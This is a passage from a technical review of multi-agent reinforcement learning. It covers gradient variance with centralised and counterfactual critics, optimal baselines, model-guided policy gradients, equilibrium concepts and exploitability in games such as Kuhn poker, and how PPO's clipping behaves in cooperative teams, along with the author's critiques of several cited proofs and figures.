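In both of the one-step games above, B is 2, ε is 0.5 and γ plays no part, so the limit is n − 1. The headcount game reaches this limit. In the all-or-nothing game with ten agents, the limit is 9 but the actual difference is about 0.004. The theorem therefore gives the most variance that the other agents can add, and the amount they add in a given game may be far smaller. It also limits only the variance, whereas the main problem in the all-or-nothing game was the size of the variance relative to the gradient.

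The proof assumes that both critics are exact. It also adds the variances of different time steps, which is correct only if the steps are uncorrelated. Kuba and colleagues study teams with a shared reward, but the algebra involves only one value function, so it also applies to one agent's own return in a game with separate rewards. In that case, ε measures how much the other agents can affect that return.

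### Subtracting what the others did

In the headcount game, an agent could remove the noise by subtracting the other agents' contributions from the reward. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reviews difference rewards, an older idea that does this in general. Each agent receives the team's reward minus the reward the team would have earned without that agent. Calculating what the team would have earned requires access to the reward function or a simulator.

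COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, asks a centralised critic instead. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages the critic's value over everything agent i might have done:

b(s, a⁻ⁱ) = Σ πⁱ(aⁱ | s) Q(s, a⁻ⁱ, aⁱ)

This counterfactual baseline depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's own, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Kuba and colleagues prove that with this baseline, the extra variance compared with an own-action critic has a bound that does not depend on the number of agents. The extra variance is at most (Bε)² / (1 − γ²), where ε now refers only to agent i.

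How much this helps depends on the reward. With ten agents and exact critics, the relative variances in the two games are:

| Weight on the agent's action | Headcount | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 109 | 1,023 |
| Team reward minus its average | 9 | 1,022 |
| Team reward minus COMA's baseline | 0 | 511 |
| Own-action critic's value minus the average | 0 | 0 |

In the headcount game, the others' contributions add to the agent's own, and COMA's baseline removes them completely. In the all-or-nothing game, the agent's choice matters only when the other nine have all chosen 1. COMA lets the agent learn from every such round, even if it chose 0, but the agent still has to wait for one to occur. Difference rewards don't help in this game if "without the agent" means that it chose 0, because the amount to subtract is then always zero.

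Yang and Liu also discuss methods that learn to split the team's value into a part for each agent. Some of these methods assume that the parts add up to the team's value, as in the headcount game. Others assume only that the team's value never falls when an agent's part rises. That weaker assumption is flexible enough for the all-or-nothing game but not for the matching game, where whether A is a better choice than B depends on what the partner does.

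### The optimal baseline

COMA's baseline isn't the best one possible. Kuba and colleagues divide the variance of agent i's gradient into three sources: the state, the other agents' actions and agent i's own action. A baseline can reduce only the third, and they show that the baseline that reduces it most is

b* = E[ Q × ‖∇ log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log π‖² ]

where the averages run over agent i's own actions. Like COMA's baseline, this is a weighted average of the critic's values. But COMA weights each action by its probability alone, while the optimal baseline also weights it by how strongly choosing it would move the policy.

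They illustrate this with an agent that has three actions while the other agents' actions stay fixed.

| Action | Probability | Value | Squared length of ∇ log π | Value minus COMA's baseline | Value minus optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.06 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.46 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.46 | 88.3 | 56.3 |

COMA's baseline is 11.7, close to the value of the common first action. But choosing that action barely changes the policy, so it adds little variance even if the baseline is far from its value. Most of the variance comes from the two rare actions, and the optimal baseline of about 43.65 lies between their values.

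Kuba and colleagues report a variance of 1,321 without a baseline, 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one. The COMA figure contains a small arithmetic error and should be 1,020. By their theorem, the extra variance from using COMA's baseline instead of the optimal one is the squared distance between the two baselines times the average squared length of ∇ log π, which is (43.65 − 11.7)² × 0.34, or about 347. An agent using COMA's baseline would need about one and a half times as many samples as one using the optimal baseline to reach the same accuracy.

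Computing ∇ log π for every parameter of a large network would be too slow, so they measured its length at the output layer instead. They tested this version on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponents, and on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot, such as a leg. Each result comes from five training runs.

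On three easy StarCraft maps, the optimal baseline made COMA's training more stable and raised its rewards. It also improved a multi-agent version of PPO on harder maps, where the win rate on one map rose from zero to 90%. On the robot tasks, it improved PPO's performance in most cases, but the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by only 3% to 9%.

The optimal baseline doesn't consistently help more as agents are added, although Kuba and colleagues say it does. They cite a 40% reduction in the variance of the gradient's size on a map with 27 agents, but on a map with only three agents the standard deviation fell by about two-thirds, which is a larger reduction. The theory doesn't predict a growing benefit either, since the optimal baseline reduces only the noise from an agent's own choices. In the all-or-nothing game, no baseline can improve on COMA's 511.

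These experiments also leave out generalised advantage estimation, which uses a different kind of critic. They show that the optimal baseline improves on a simpler baseline in the same setup, but not that it improves on PPO in its usual form.

### Which critic gives the better signal?

So far, the evidence seems to clearly favour a critic that is given only its own agent's action. Its gradient was free of noise in both one-step games, and Kuba and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, when both critics are exact, a centralised critic's gradient is at least as noisy. However, Lowe and colleagues recommend a centralised critic partly because it reduces variance.

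These claims are about different stages of learning. Once all the actions are known, the reward in the all-or-nothing game is certain, so a centralised critic can learn the value of a joint action from one example. An own-action critic has to learn that choosing 1 is worth 1/512 on average, from rewards that are almost always 0 and occasionally 1. It gives a steady signal only after it has averaged out the other agents' randomness, and assuming an exact critic leaves out the learning this takes. The centralised critic has more values to learn, however, because ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

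The own-action critic's average also goes out of date when the other agents change. Suppose an agent in the matching game chooses A or B with equal probability, and its parameter is the log-odds of A. If its partner has just switched from choosing A 90% of the time to 10%, the agent's true gradient has changed from +0.2 to −0.2.

| | Gradient samples after the switch | Average | Standard deviation |
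|---|---|---|---|
| Own-action critic, not yet updated | always +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Own-action critic, updated | always −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Centralised critic with COMA's baseline | −0.25 in 90% of rounds, +0.25 in 10% | −0.2 | 0.15 |

The outdated critic has no variance, but it consistently pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and taking more gradient samples won't correct this. The centralised critic's samples are noisy, but they are correct on average immediately after the switch, at least in a one-step game like this.

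An agent that knows the others' current policies can keep the benefits of a centralised critic and remove the noise caused by the others' choice of actions. It does this by averaging the critic's values over those actions, weighted by their probability. With ten agents and two actions each, the average covers 512 combinations of the others' actions. Sampling some of these combinations takes less computation and requires no further interaction with the environment, but it brings back some of the noise.

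The better choice of critic therefore depends on whether the other agents change slowly enough for an own-action critic to learn accurate averages from the available data.

### Using a model of the system

All these methods extract each agent's signal from the team's reward. Yang and Liu's method, descent-guided policy gradient, adds a second signal based on an analytical model of the system. For many engineering systems, such a model can describe an efficient state, but not how each agent should act. The method trains agents partly by whether their actions move the system towards that state.

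One test problem is cloud scheduling, where each agent assigns tasks to servers. In the model's reference state, each server's load is proportional to its capacity. If two servers have capacities of 3 and 1 and the total load is 8, the reference loads are 6 and 2. If the actual loads after a round are 5 and 3, the small server has one unit too many and the large server one too few. An agent that placed a task of size 1 on the small server then gets a guidance value of +1, which makes that choice less likely in future, while placing the same task on the large server gives −1 and makes that choice more likely.

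To compute this value, an agent needs only the size of its task and the excess load on the server it chose. Yang and Liu assume that the load on any one server changes by a limited amount per step, whatever the number of agents. Under this assumption, the noise in the guidance doesn't grow with the team. The full update combines the two signals:

update = (1 − α) × ordinary policy gradient − α × gradient of the distance from the reference

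The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

They measured both kinds of noise in a one-step congestion game, where N agents each assign one unit of demand to one of N resources and share the penalty for overloading them. The game is simple enough that the exact gradient can be computed. The variance of the ordinary estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, which is slightly faster than linear growth. The variance of the guidance signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

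This is direct evidence that noise from other agents can grow roughly in line with their number, although it comes from one game with a particular cost function. Yang and Liu also list COMA's variance as growing linearly. That conflicts with the limit Kuba and colleagues proved, unless the critic is inaccurate or each agent's influence on the reward grows with the team. In the headcount game, COMA's baseline removes all the noise at any team size, so linear growth isn't inevitable.

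In cloud scheduling with two agents, the new method did about as well as two multi-agent versions of PPO. With ten agents, it scored −9.7, while both versions of PPO scored about −29 despite training for two and a half times as many episodes. Yang and Liu then trained teams of up to 1,500 agents on cloud scheduling and on a power-supply problem. On average, the teams came within 10% of their final reward in fewer than ten episodes. Yang and Liu left PPO out of these larger tests because it failed to converge.

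However, the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the guided agents also received expert knowledge about what a good state looks like, which would help even if every gradient were exact. A fairer test would give PPO the same knowledge in another form, such as an extra reward for approaching the reference state. In cloud scheduling, a simple central rule that assigns tasks using the state of all servers scored −10.66 with 1,500 agents, close to the guided method's −10.41. The rule did slightly better than the guided method in teams of up to 100.

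The claim that the variance doesn't depend on the number of agents holds only if α moves closer to 1 as the team grows, so that the ordinary gradient gradually drops out of the update. In the experiments with 100 or more agents, α stayed at 0.9, so the ordinary gradient kept a weight of 0.1 and its variance was multiplied by 0.01. With the variances from the congestion game at 1,500 agents, the combined update would have a variance of at least 59. That is far below 5,700, but it would still grow with the team.

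Relying more heavily on the guidance is safe only if moving towards the reference state always improves the team's return. Yang and Liu prove that, in cloud scheduling, moving towards this state reduces a measure of load imbalance, but they assume that reducing this imbalance improves the actual objective. They acknowledge that problems without a suitable reference state need another kind of guidance.

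## Why does PPO need to be restated as a game, and which game?

PPO adjusts a policy π to increase its expected return η(π). In a game, agent i's expected return ηⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) also depends on the other agents' policies, π⁻ⁱ, so "maximise expected return" is an incomplete objective until we specify those policies. This problem is separate from non-stationarity and variance, and it would remain even if every agent could compute its gradient exactly.

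Littman observed that often no policy is best against every opponent. In the two-robot delivery game, robot 1 should take the corridor if robot 2 always takes the detour, but the detour if robot 2 always takes the corridor.

### Best responses and Nash equilibria

Once the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary MDP again, and the policy that does best in it is a best response. PPO's original objective therefore still makes sense against a frozen opponent, such as the football player that Littman's challenger learned to beat. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that the objective requires a particular opponent or a known distribution of opponents. Finding that distribution may be impractical, and it may not exist.

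The usual alternative is to look for policies that are best responses to one another. A joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other policy πⁱ it could adopt,

ηⁱ(πⁱ*, π⁻ⁱ*) ≥ ηⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ*)

No agent can then gain by changing its own policy alone. Zhang and colleagues note that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one Nash equilibrium, but it may have several. The delivery game has three in which each robot follows the same policy at every visit to the fork:

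| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Return of robot 1 | Return of robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Detour | 10 | 3 |
| Detour | Corridor | 3 | 10 |
| Corridor 92.1% of the time | Corridor 92.1% of the time | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the corridor is worth 0.079 × 10 + 0.921 × 0.8 × 3 = 3 to each robot, the same as the detour, so neither gains by switching. The definition doesn't favour any of the three equilibria. If robot 1 plays its part of the first equilibrium and robot 2 plays its part of the second, both take the corridor every time and neither delivers. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a group settles on a good equilibrium and avoids bad ones.

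When agents' rewards are neither shared nor directly opposed, Nash equilibria can also be hard to compute. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as intractable and discuss a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which lets agents coordinate their choices. Suppose a coin tossed at the start gives one robot the corridor for the whole episode and sends the other on the detour. Each robot earns 6.5 on average. A robot that ignores the coin does best by trying the corridor once and taking the detour if it is blocked, which earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 6.2, so neither robot gains by ignoring the coin.

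Zhang and colleagues report the objection that aiming for equilibrium assumes agents can reason perfectly about each other, which real learners can't. Another reasonable goal is to find the learning method that does best against a given class of opponents. This suits a designer who knows roughly which opponents the agent will face.

### Measuring how exploitable a policy is

Nash equilibrium gives a stronger guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) notes that an equilibrium policy there minimises a player's worst-case losses, but that the guarantee is less clear with more than two players.

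Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from this ideal. Let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected return, which player 2 tries to make as small as possible. Rudolph and colleagues define

exploitability = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where the maximum is over all policies π₁′ that player 1 could use against π₂, and the minimum is over all policies π₂′ that player 2 could use against π₁. This is what a worst-case opponent wins on average if it plays each side half the time.

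In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players always choose rock, the best reply for either is paper, so the maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1. Exploitability is therefore ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1, the highest possible. If both choose uniformly at random, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often, so the maximum, the minimum and exploitability are all 0.

| Policy of both players | Return against itself | Exploitability |
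|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows why the usual learning curve can't measure progress here. An agent training against a copy of itself gets an average reward of 0 whether its policy is the best or the worst. Matches between different agents can also mislead, because always-rock beats always-scissors but loses to always-paper.

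Some authors leave out the factor of ½. Srinivasan and colleagues add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response and call the total NashConv. Always-rock has a NashConv of 2.

A policy with low exploitability is safe, but it doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the uniform policy breaks even, while always playing paper wins every round. Rudolph and colleagues say that in complex games, even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably in practice. Computing exploitability in large games takes a lot of computation because it requires finding the best of all possible replies. Training one challenger gives only a lower bound, since a better challenger might win more.

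### Which model fits which situation?

The Markov game in the first section assumes that every agent sees the full state. If agents see only part of it, the model must also specify what each one observes, and it is called a partially observable stochastic game ("stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game). If all agents also share one reward, it is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

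A shared reward simplifies the goal, because the team can again maximise a single number. Zhang and colleagues note that the team's best joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium may not be the best joint policy. Suppose two partners each earn 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, but it earns them half of what they would get if both chose A.

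An extensive-form game represents play as a tree. Each branch is a move by one player or by chance, such as a card being dealt, and the players receive their payoffs at the end. A history is the sequence of moves leading to a point in the tree. An information set groups the histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. In poker, these histories differ only in the cards the opponent might hold. The player cannot distinguish them, so its policy must give the same action probabilities at every history in the set.

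The tree can also represent simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1 can choose first as long as player 2 doesn't see the choice, so player 2 has one information set containing all three possibilities.

| Situation | Model | Example | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent learns and the others' policies are fixed | MDP, if the agent sees the full state | A challenger training against a frozen football player | Best response |
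| A team shares one reward and each member sees only part of the state | Dec-POMDP | StarCraft units that each see part of the battlefield | Highest team return |
| Agents have their own rewards and all see the state | Markov game | Two delivery robots at a fork | Nash equilibrium, or low exploitability in a two-player contest |
| Agents have their own rewards and each sees only part of the state | Partially observable stochastic game | A pursuit in which the defender doesn't know who holds the key | As above |
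| Players move in a tree with hidden information and a definite end | Extensive-form game | Poker | As above |

The last two models overlap. Rudolph and colleagues write their games with states, observations and transitions, as in reinforcement learning, and note that this formulation is equivalent to an extensive-form game with perfect recall. Perfect recall means players remember everything they have observed and done.

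This assumption matters for the theory. Zhang and colleagues describe partially observable Markov games as hard to solve even when the agents cooperate, whereas extensive-form games with perfect recall allow efficient algorithms under mild conditions. Kuhn's theorem shows that players with perfect recall can do just as well by randomising separately at each decision as by choosing a complete plan at random before the game. PPO's policies randomise at each decision, but a PPO agent whose network receives only the latest observation doesn't have perfect recall. It needs a memory, or its own history as an input.

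### Why the opponent's other moves matter

In a game with hidden information, an action's value depends on what the opponent would have done in situations that may not have occurred. Kuhn poker is a simple example with three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts 1 into the pot and receives one card. Player 1 can then bet 1 more or check (pass without betting). If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose 1, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2 from the other.

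Suppose player 2 holds the Queen and player 1 bets. Player 1 must have the Jack or the King, and these two histories form one information set. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King. Suppose player 1 always bets with the King and bluffs with probability x when holding the Jack. The two cards were equally likely at the deal, so after a bet player 1 has the King with probability 1/(1 + x).

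| Probability of bluffing, x | Probability of the King after a bet | Value of calling | Value of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −2 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 75% | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −1 |

Player 2 should fold if player 1 never bluffs and call if player 1 always bluffs. Player 1 has no moves left after a call, so the difference comes only from what player 2 should believe about the hidden card. Even when player 1 has the King, the right decision for player 2 depends on how often player 1 would have bet with the Jack.

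If the cards were face up, calling against the King would always be worth −2, no matter how often player 1 bluffed. In a Markov game with a visible state, an action's value depends on the other players' current and future moves, but not on what they would have done had the state been different.

Kuhn poker also shows why equilibrium play often has to be random. If player 1 bets with the Jack a third as often as with the King, player 2 gains nothing by calling more or folding more. The game has no equilibrium in which both players always make the same move in the same situation. When both players play an equilibrium strategy, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 per hand because it moves first. This is why the exploitability formula covers both seats.

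### Ordinary and counterfactual values

The values in the table are ordinary action values, Q. They average over the histories in the information set according to how likely each one is once player 2 has got there. Methods for solving extensive-form games traditionally use counterfactual values instead. For an information set I and an action a,

CF(I, a) = Σ (probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to h) × Q(h, a)

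where the sum runs over the histories h in I. The player's own earlier moves are left out of the probability, as if it had played on purpose to reach I. Srinivasan and colleagues show that with perfect recall, CF is simply Q multiplied by the total probability that chance and the opponent allow I to be reached.

Two deals give player 2 the Queen, and each has probability 1/6. Player 2 therefore holds the Queen and faces a bet with probability (1 + x)/6.

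| x | Probability of reaching the decision | Q(call) − Q(fold) | CF(call) − CF(fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | −1 | −1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | +1 | +1/3 |

At any one moment, both kinds of value favour the same action, but they can disagree when a method adds them up over time. Suppose player 1 never bluffs in one round of training and always bluffs in the next. The ordinary differences between calling and folding add up to 0, which would make the two actions equally good. The counterfactual differences add up to +1/6, in favour of calling. Over the two rounds, player 1 has bluffed with the Jack half the time, so a bet means the King with probability 2/3. Calling is then worth −2/3 and folding −1. The counterfactual total is right because it gives the second round twice the weight, and player 2 faces a bet twice as often in that round.

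Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) relies on these totals. At each information set, it records how much better each action would have done than the policy in use, and it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the error falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and that this line of work had essentially solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em poker by 2015. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states.

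### Why this seemed to rule out policy gradients

PPO learns from complete games played with its current policies, so a player's earlier moves affect how often it trains on later decisions. If player 1 checks with the Queen only 1% of the time, it will rarely have to decide whether to call a bet after checking. Sampled play therefore gives that decision a hundredth of its counterfactual weight. To recover the counterfactual value, a method must multiply each of these samples by 100, which greatly increases the variance.

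Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, distinguish three values that a method could use:

| Value | Weight on Q | Estimating it from sampled games |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Average the returns that follow each visit |
| Counterfactual | Probability that chance and the opponent allow the visit | Divide by the player's own probability of getting there |
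| Trajectory | Probability of the visit under everyone's play | Average over all games, counting those without a visit as 0 |

Exploring many more branches in each round avoids the division, but this quickly becomes impractical. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the board game Stratego, a standard method of this kind would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per round, compared with at most 4,000 in a single sampled game.

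CFR's guarantee is also hard to use with neural networks because it applies to the average policy. Averaging the parameters of many networks doesn't average their behaviour, so researchers either store old networks and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the average. For both reasons, the methods with guarantees seemed a poor fit for policy gradients. Policy gradients also tend to cycle (see the section on competition).

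### What restating the problem changes

Restating PPO's problem as a game can change three things: the objective, the yardstick of success and the update rule.

PPO's objective has to change because it needs either fixed policies for the other agents or a solution concept. The way we measure performance has to change too, because reward in self-play doesn't measure how exploitable a policy is. In a team, a score means little unless we also report the partners. In the matching game, for example, the value of choosing A depended on the partner.

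The case for changing the update rule is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the policy gradient theorem still holds with several agents and hidden information, so an agent can estimate its gradient against the others' current policies from sampled play. They add that this doesn't require the Markov property if the agent uses complete returns (λ = 1 in generalised advantage estimation). A smaller λ can bias the gradient if the critic's input leaves out relevant history. They also show that the kind of advantage PPO uses is a counterfactual regret divided by the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves needed to reach the decision, so policy-gradient and regret-based methods are more closely related than they seemed.

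But following a correct gradient doesn't necessarily lead to an equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) says that single-agent policy-gradient methods are often unsound in games with hidden information, and that the successful remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that earlier convergence proofs for such methods did not cover policies that set probabilities separately at each decision, as PPO's do, but that recent work has extended the proofs to these policies.

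Liu and colleagues prove that a policy-gradient method can find a policy with low exploitability in two-player zero-sum games without using counterfactual values. Their method uses trajectory values, a penalty that favours random play and a minimum amount of exploration, and it takes smaller learning steps at early decisions than at later ones. Early moves determine how often the players reach each later decision, so changing them slowly keeps the weights on later decisions nearly constant. Under these conditions, at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to the equilibrium of the penalised game. If the penalty is small, that policy is also hard to exploit in the original game. Finding it requires checking exploitability regularly during training.

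This proof doesn't cover PPO, but the conditions may be stricter than necessary. In experiments on four small games, including Kuhn poker, Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every decision, and their method still did better than versions of CFR that learn from sampled games. Rudolph and colleagues go further and suggest that PPO can work with its existing formula, which already limits the size of updates and usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. They argue that PPO's poor reputation in these games may come from bad settings, especially too small an entropy bonus, and they tested this on five larger games.

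## Does PPO still improve reliably in a cooperative team?

When all agents share one reward, they again have a single quantity to improve, so we can ask whether an update made the team better. For one agent, TRPO's bound guarantees that a small enough update improves performance. In a team, however, each agent evaluates its update using data collected before its teammates' policies change too.

### Independent and multi-agent PPO

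The simplest way to use PPO in a team is to have each agent run it separately. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed this as independent PPO (IPPO) in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* Each agent computes and clips its own probability ratio. Its policy and critic receive only its own observations, and it learns from the team's shared reward.

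Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), as Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) define it in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, changes only the critic. During training, the critic also receives global information, such as the positions of units that the agent can't see. The policies still use only local observations.

Unlike the critic that Lowe and colleagues proposed, MAPPO's critic receives the state but not the other agents' actions, so it can't remove the noise from teammates' random choices. In the headcount game, where there is nothing to observe, both critics would learn the same average reward and the gradient estimates would be equally noisy.

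In both papers, "independent" agents of the same kind usually share one policy network and one critic network, which learn from all of those agents' experience, so the agents don't train in isolation.

### The StarCraft results

In 2020, most researchers expected independent learners to do worse than methods with centralised training. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO beat QMIX, a leading method that learns to split the team's value among the agents, on three difficult StarCraft maps. It also beat an early version of MAPPO. Yu and colleagues then tested IPPO and MAPPO with a different setup, and the two performed almost equally well.

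| Map | IPPO, 2020 | Early MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 6h vs 8z | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% |

These are median win rates. MAPPO's rise from 0% to 100% on one map shows how much the results depend on implementation. One likely reason for the rise is the critic's input. StarCraft's global state omits facts about the individual agent, such as which actions it can take, and Yu and colleagues got better results when they added the agent's own observation. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because results on the harder maps varied widely between training runs.

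Global information mattered more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points and MAPPO 23.9. With five players, IPPO fell to 20.8 while MAPPO scored 23.0.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also removed parts of IPPO to see which ones mattered. IPPO did badly without policy clipping, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up the difference. They suggest that clipping protects agents from some of the non-stationarity their teammates cause.

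Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared MAPPO with two new methods on three hard StarCraft maps. All three methods won every game, and the researchers concluded that the StarCraft benchmark was too easy to tell them apart.

Both MAPPO and IPPO remain in use. *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games* (Hu and Xia, 2025) lists MAPPO among the state-of-the-art policy-gradient methods. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses IPPO as its main baseline for teams of dissimilar agents and builds its own method on it. These papers show that researchers still consider the two methods worth comparing against, but they don't show how the methods rank against newer ones. In Yang and Liu's cloud-scheduling tests, with only ten agents, multi-agent PPO did far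 worse than a guided method, so success in StarCraft doesn't carry over to every team task.

### Joint and separate ratios

TRPO's theorem applies directly to a team treated as one agent whose action is the joint action. The probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, so the joint ratio is the product of the individual ratios. Sun and colleagues show that the single-agent guarantee carries over to this joint ratio. IPPO and MAPPO instead clip each agent's ratio separately, which allows much larger changes in the joint policy.

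| Agents | Joint ratio if each ratio is 1.2 | Joint ratio if each ratio is 0.8 | Ratio per agent that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.200 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.33 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.11 | 1.018 |

These are extreme cases. For most joint actions, some agents' ratios rise while others fall, and the changes partly cancel. Still, a clip that keeps one agent close to its old policy may not keep a team of ten close to its old joint policy.

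Separate ratios also leave out part of the change in each agent's environment. Sun and colleagues split this change into an endogenous part, caused by the agent's own update, and an exogenous part, caused by the other agents' updates. In the two-robot delivery game, if each robot takes the corridor half the time, both end up back at the fork with probability 0.25. If both raise their probability of taking it to 0.6, that probability rises to 0.36. Robot 1's ratio corrects for the 0.05 of this increase that comes from its own update (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25), but not for the 0.06 that comes from robot 2's.

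### A bound for separate ratios

Sun and colleagues argue that separate ratios can still guarantee improvement if training limits the change in all policies together. Let α now be the sum of the agents' policy changes, N the number of agents and A_max the largest absolute advantage. Their theorem states that

η(new) − η(old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × [ sum of surrogate gains − 2Nγ A_max α / (1 − γ) ]

The surrogate gains estimate how much each agent's update helps from the states that the old policies visited. Sun and colleagues conclude that the return is sure to rise if α is small enough.

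The bound doesn't support this conclusion. Each agent's surrogate gain is the sum of its changes in action probability, each multiplied by an advantage no larger than A_max. The absolute changes add up to twice the agent's policy change, so the team's total gain can't exceed 2A_max α. The penalty is Nγ/(1 − γ) times that maximum. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the value that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used, the penalty is 495 times the largest possible gain.

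Making the update smaller doesn't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink in the same proportion. In the single-agent bound, the penalty shrinks with the square of the change. The table compares the two for five agents with γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, leaving out the common factor of 1/(1 − γ).

| Total policy change α | Largest possible gain | Sun and colleagues' penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
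| 0.1 | 0.2 | 99 | 3.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 9.9 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |

The new bound can be positive only if the discount factor γ is below 1/(N + 1), which is one sixth for a team of five. Sun and colleagues correctly note that directly maximising their lower bound guarantees that performance never falls, but at ordinary discount factors the maximum is at α = 0, where no agent changes its policy.

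The penalty becomes linear near the end of the proof, where one step bounds a sum of probability changes times advantages by A_max. That sum also shrinks as the policies get closer together, and keeping that dependence would make the penalty quadratic. Hu and Xia's penalty also looks linear, but this isn't a problem because its coefficient shrinks with the policy change, which makes the penalty effectively quadratic.

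The proof also mismeasures how teammates affect one another, so restoring the missing factor wouldn't repair the theorem. It calculates the effect of agent 2's update on agent 1 by evaluating agent 2's policy at agent 1's state and action. Suppose the team's reward depends only on what agent 2 does. All of agent 1's actions are then equally good, so the formula gives a surrogate gain of zero for agent 1, even if agent 2's update lowers the team's return. At ordinary discount factors, the linear penalty is large enough to outweigh this error, but a quadratic penalty would be too small when the policy changes are small.

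A weaker guarantee still holds. The change in the joint policy is never larger than the sum of the individual changes, so the single-agent theorem holds for the team if α is set to that sum. The theorem compares the old return with a joint surrogate, which uses everyone's new policy. Agents with separate ratios maximise individual surrogates, each computed as if the teammates keep their old policies. The joint surrogate and the individual ones differ only by terms that multiply the changes of two or more agents, which become negligible for small updates. Simultaneous steps therefore improve the team's return if they are small enough, the agents know their exact advantages and the gradient isn't zero.

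The changes must be very small, though. With γ = 0.99, the quadratic penalty exceeds even the largest possible gain once α passes about 0.005. Split across a team of five, that leaves 0.001 per agent. Ordinary clipping allows changes many times larger, just as it does for a single agent. IPPO and MAPPO therefore have the same kind of theoretical support as single-agent PPO, except that the whole team shares the limit.

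### Clipping range and team size

This shared limit suggests that larger teams should use smaller clipping ranges. If an agent's ratio stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, its policy changes by at most ε. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the team's allowance by the number of agents. The direct argument leads to the same rule, so this advice doesn't depend on their theorem.

Their StarCraft experiments partly support it. With a clipping range of 0.1, the total policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. This range gave better returns than larger ones on all four maps in the comparison. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. But a range of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight, whose policies hardly improved.

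As with a single agent, clipping didn't keep the ratios inside the chosen range. On a map with five agents, some ratios passed 1.2 when the range was 0.1 and reached 1.6 when it was 0.3. They drifted further with each pass over the same batch.

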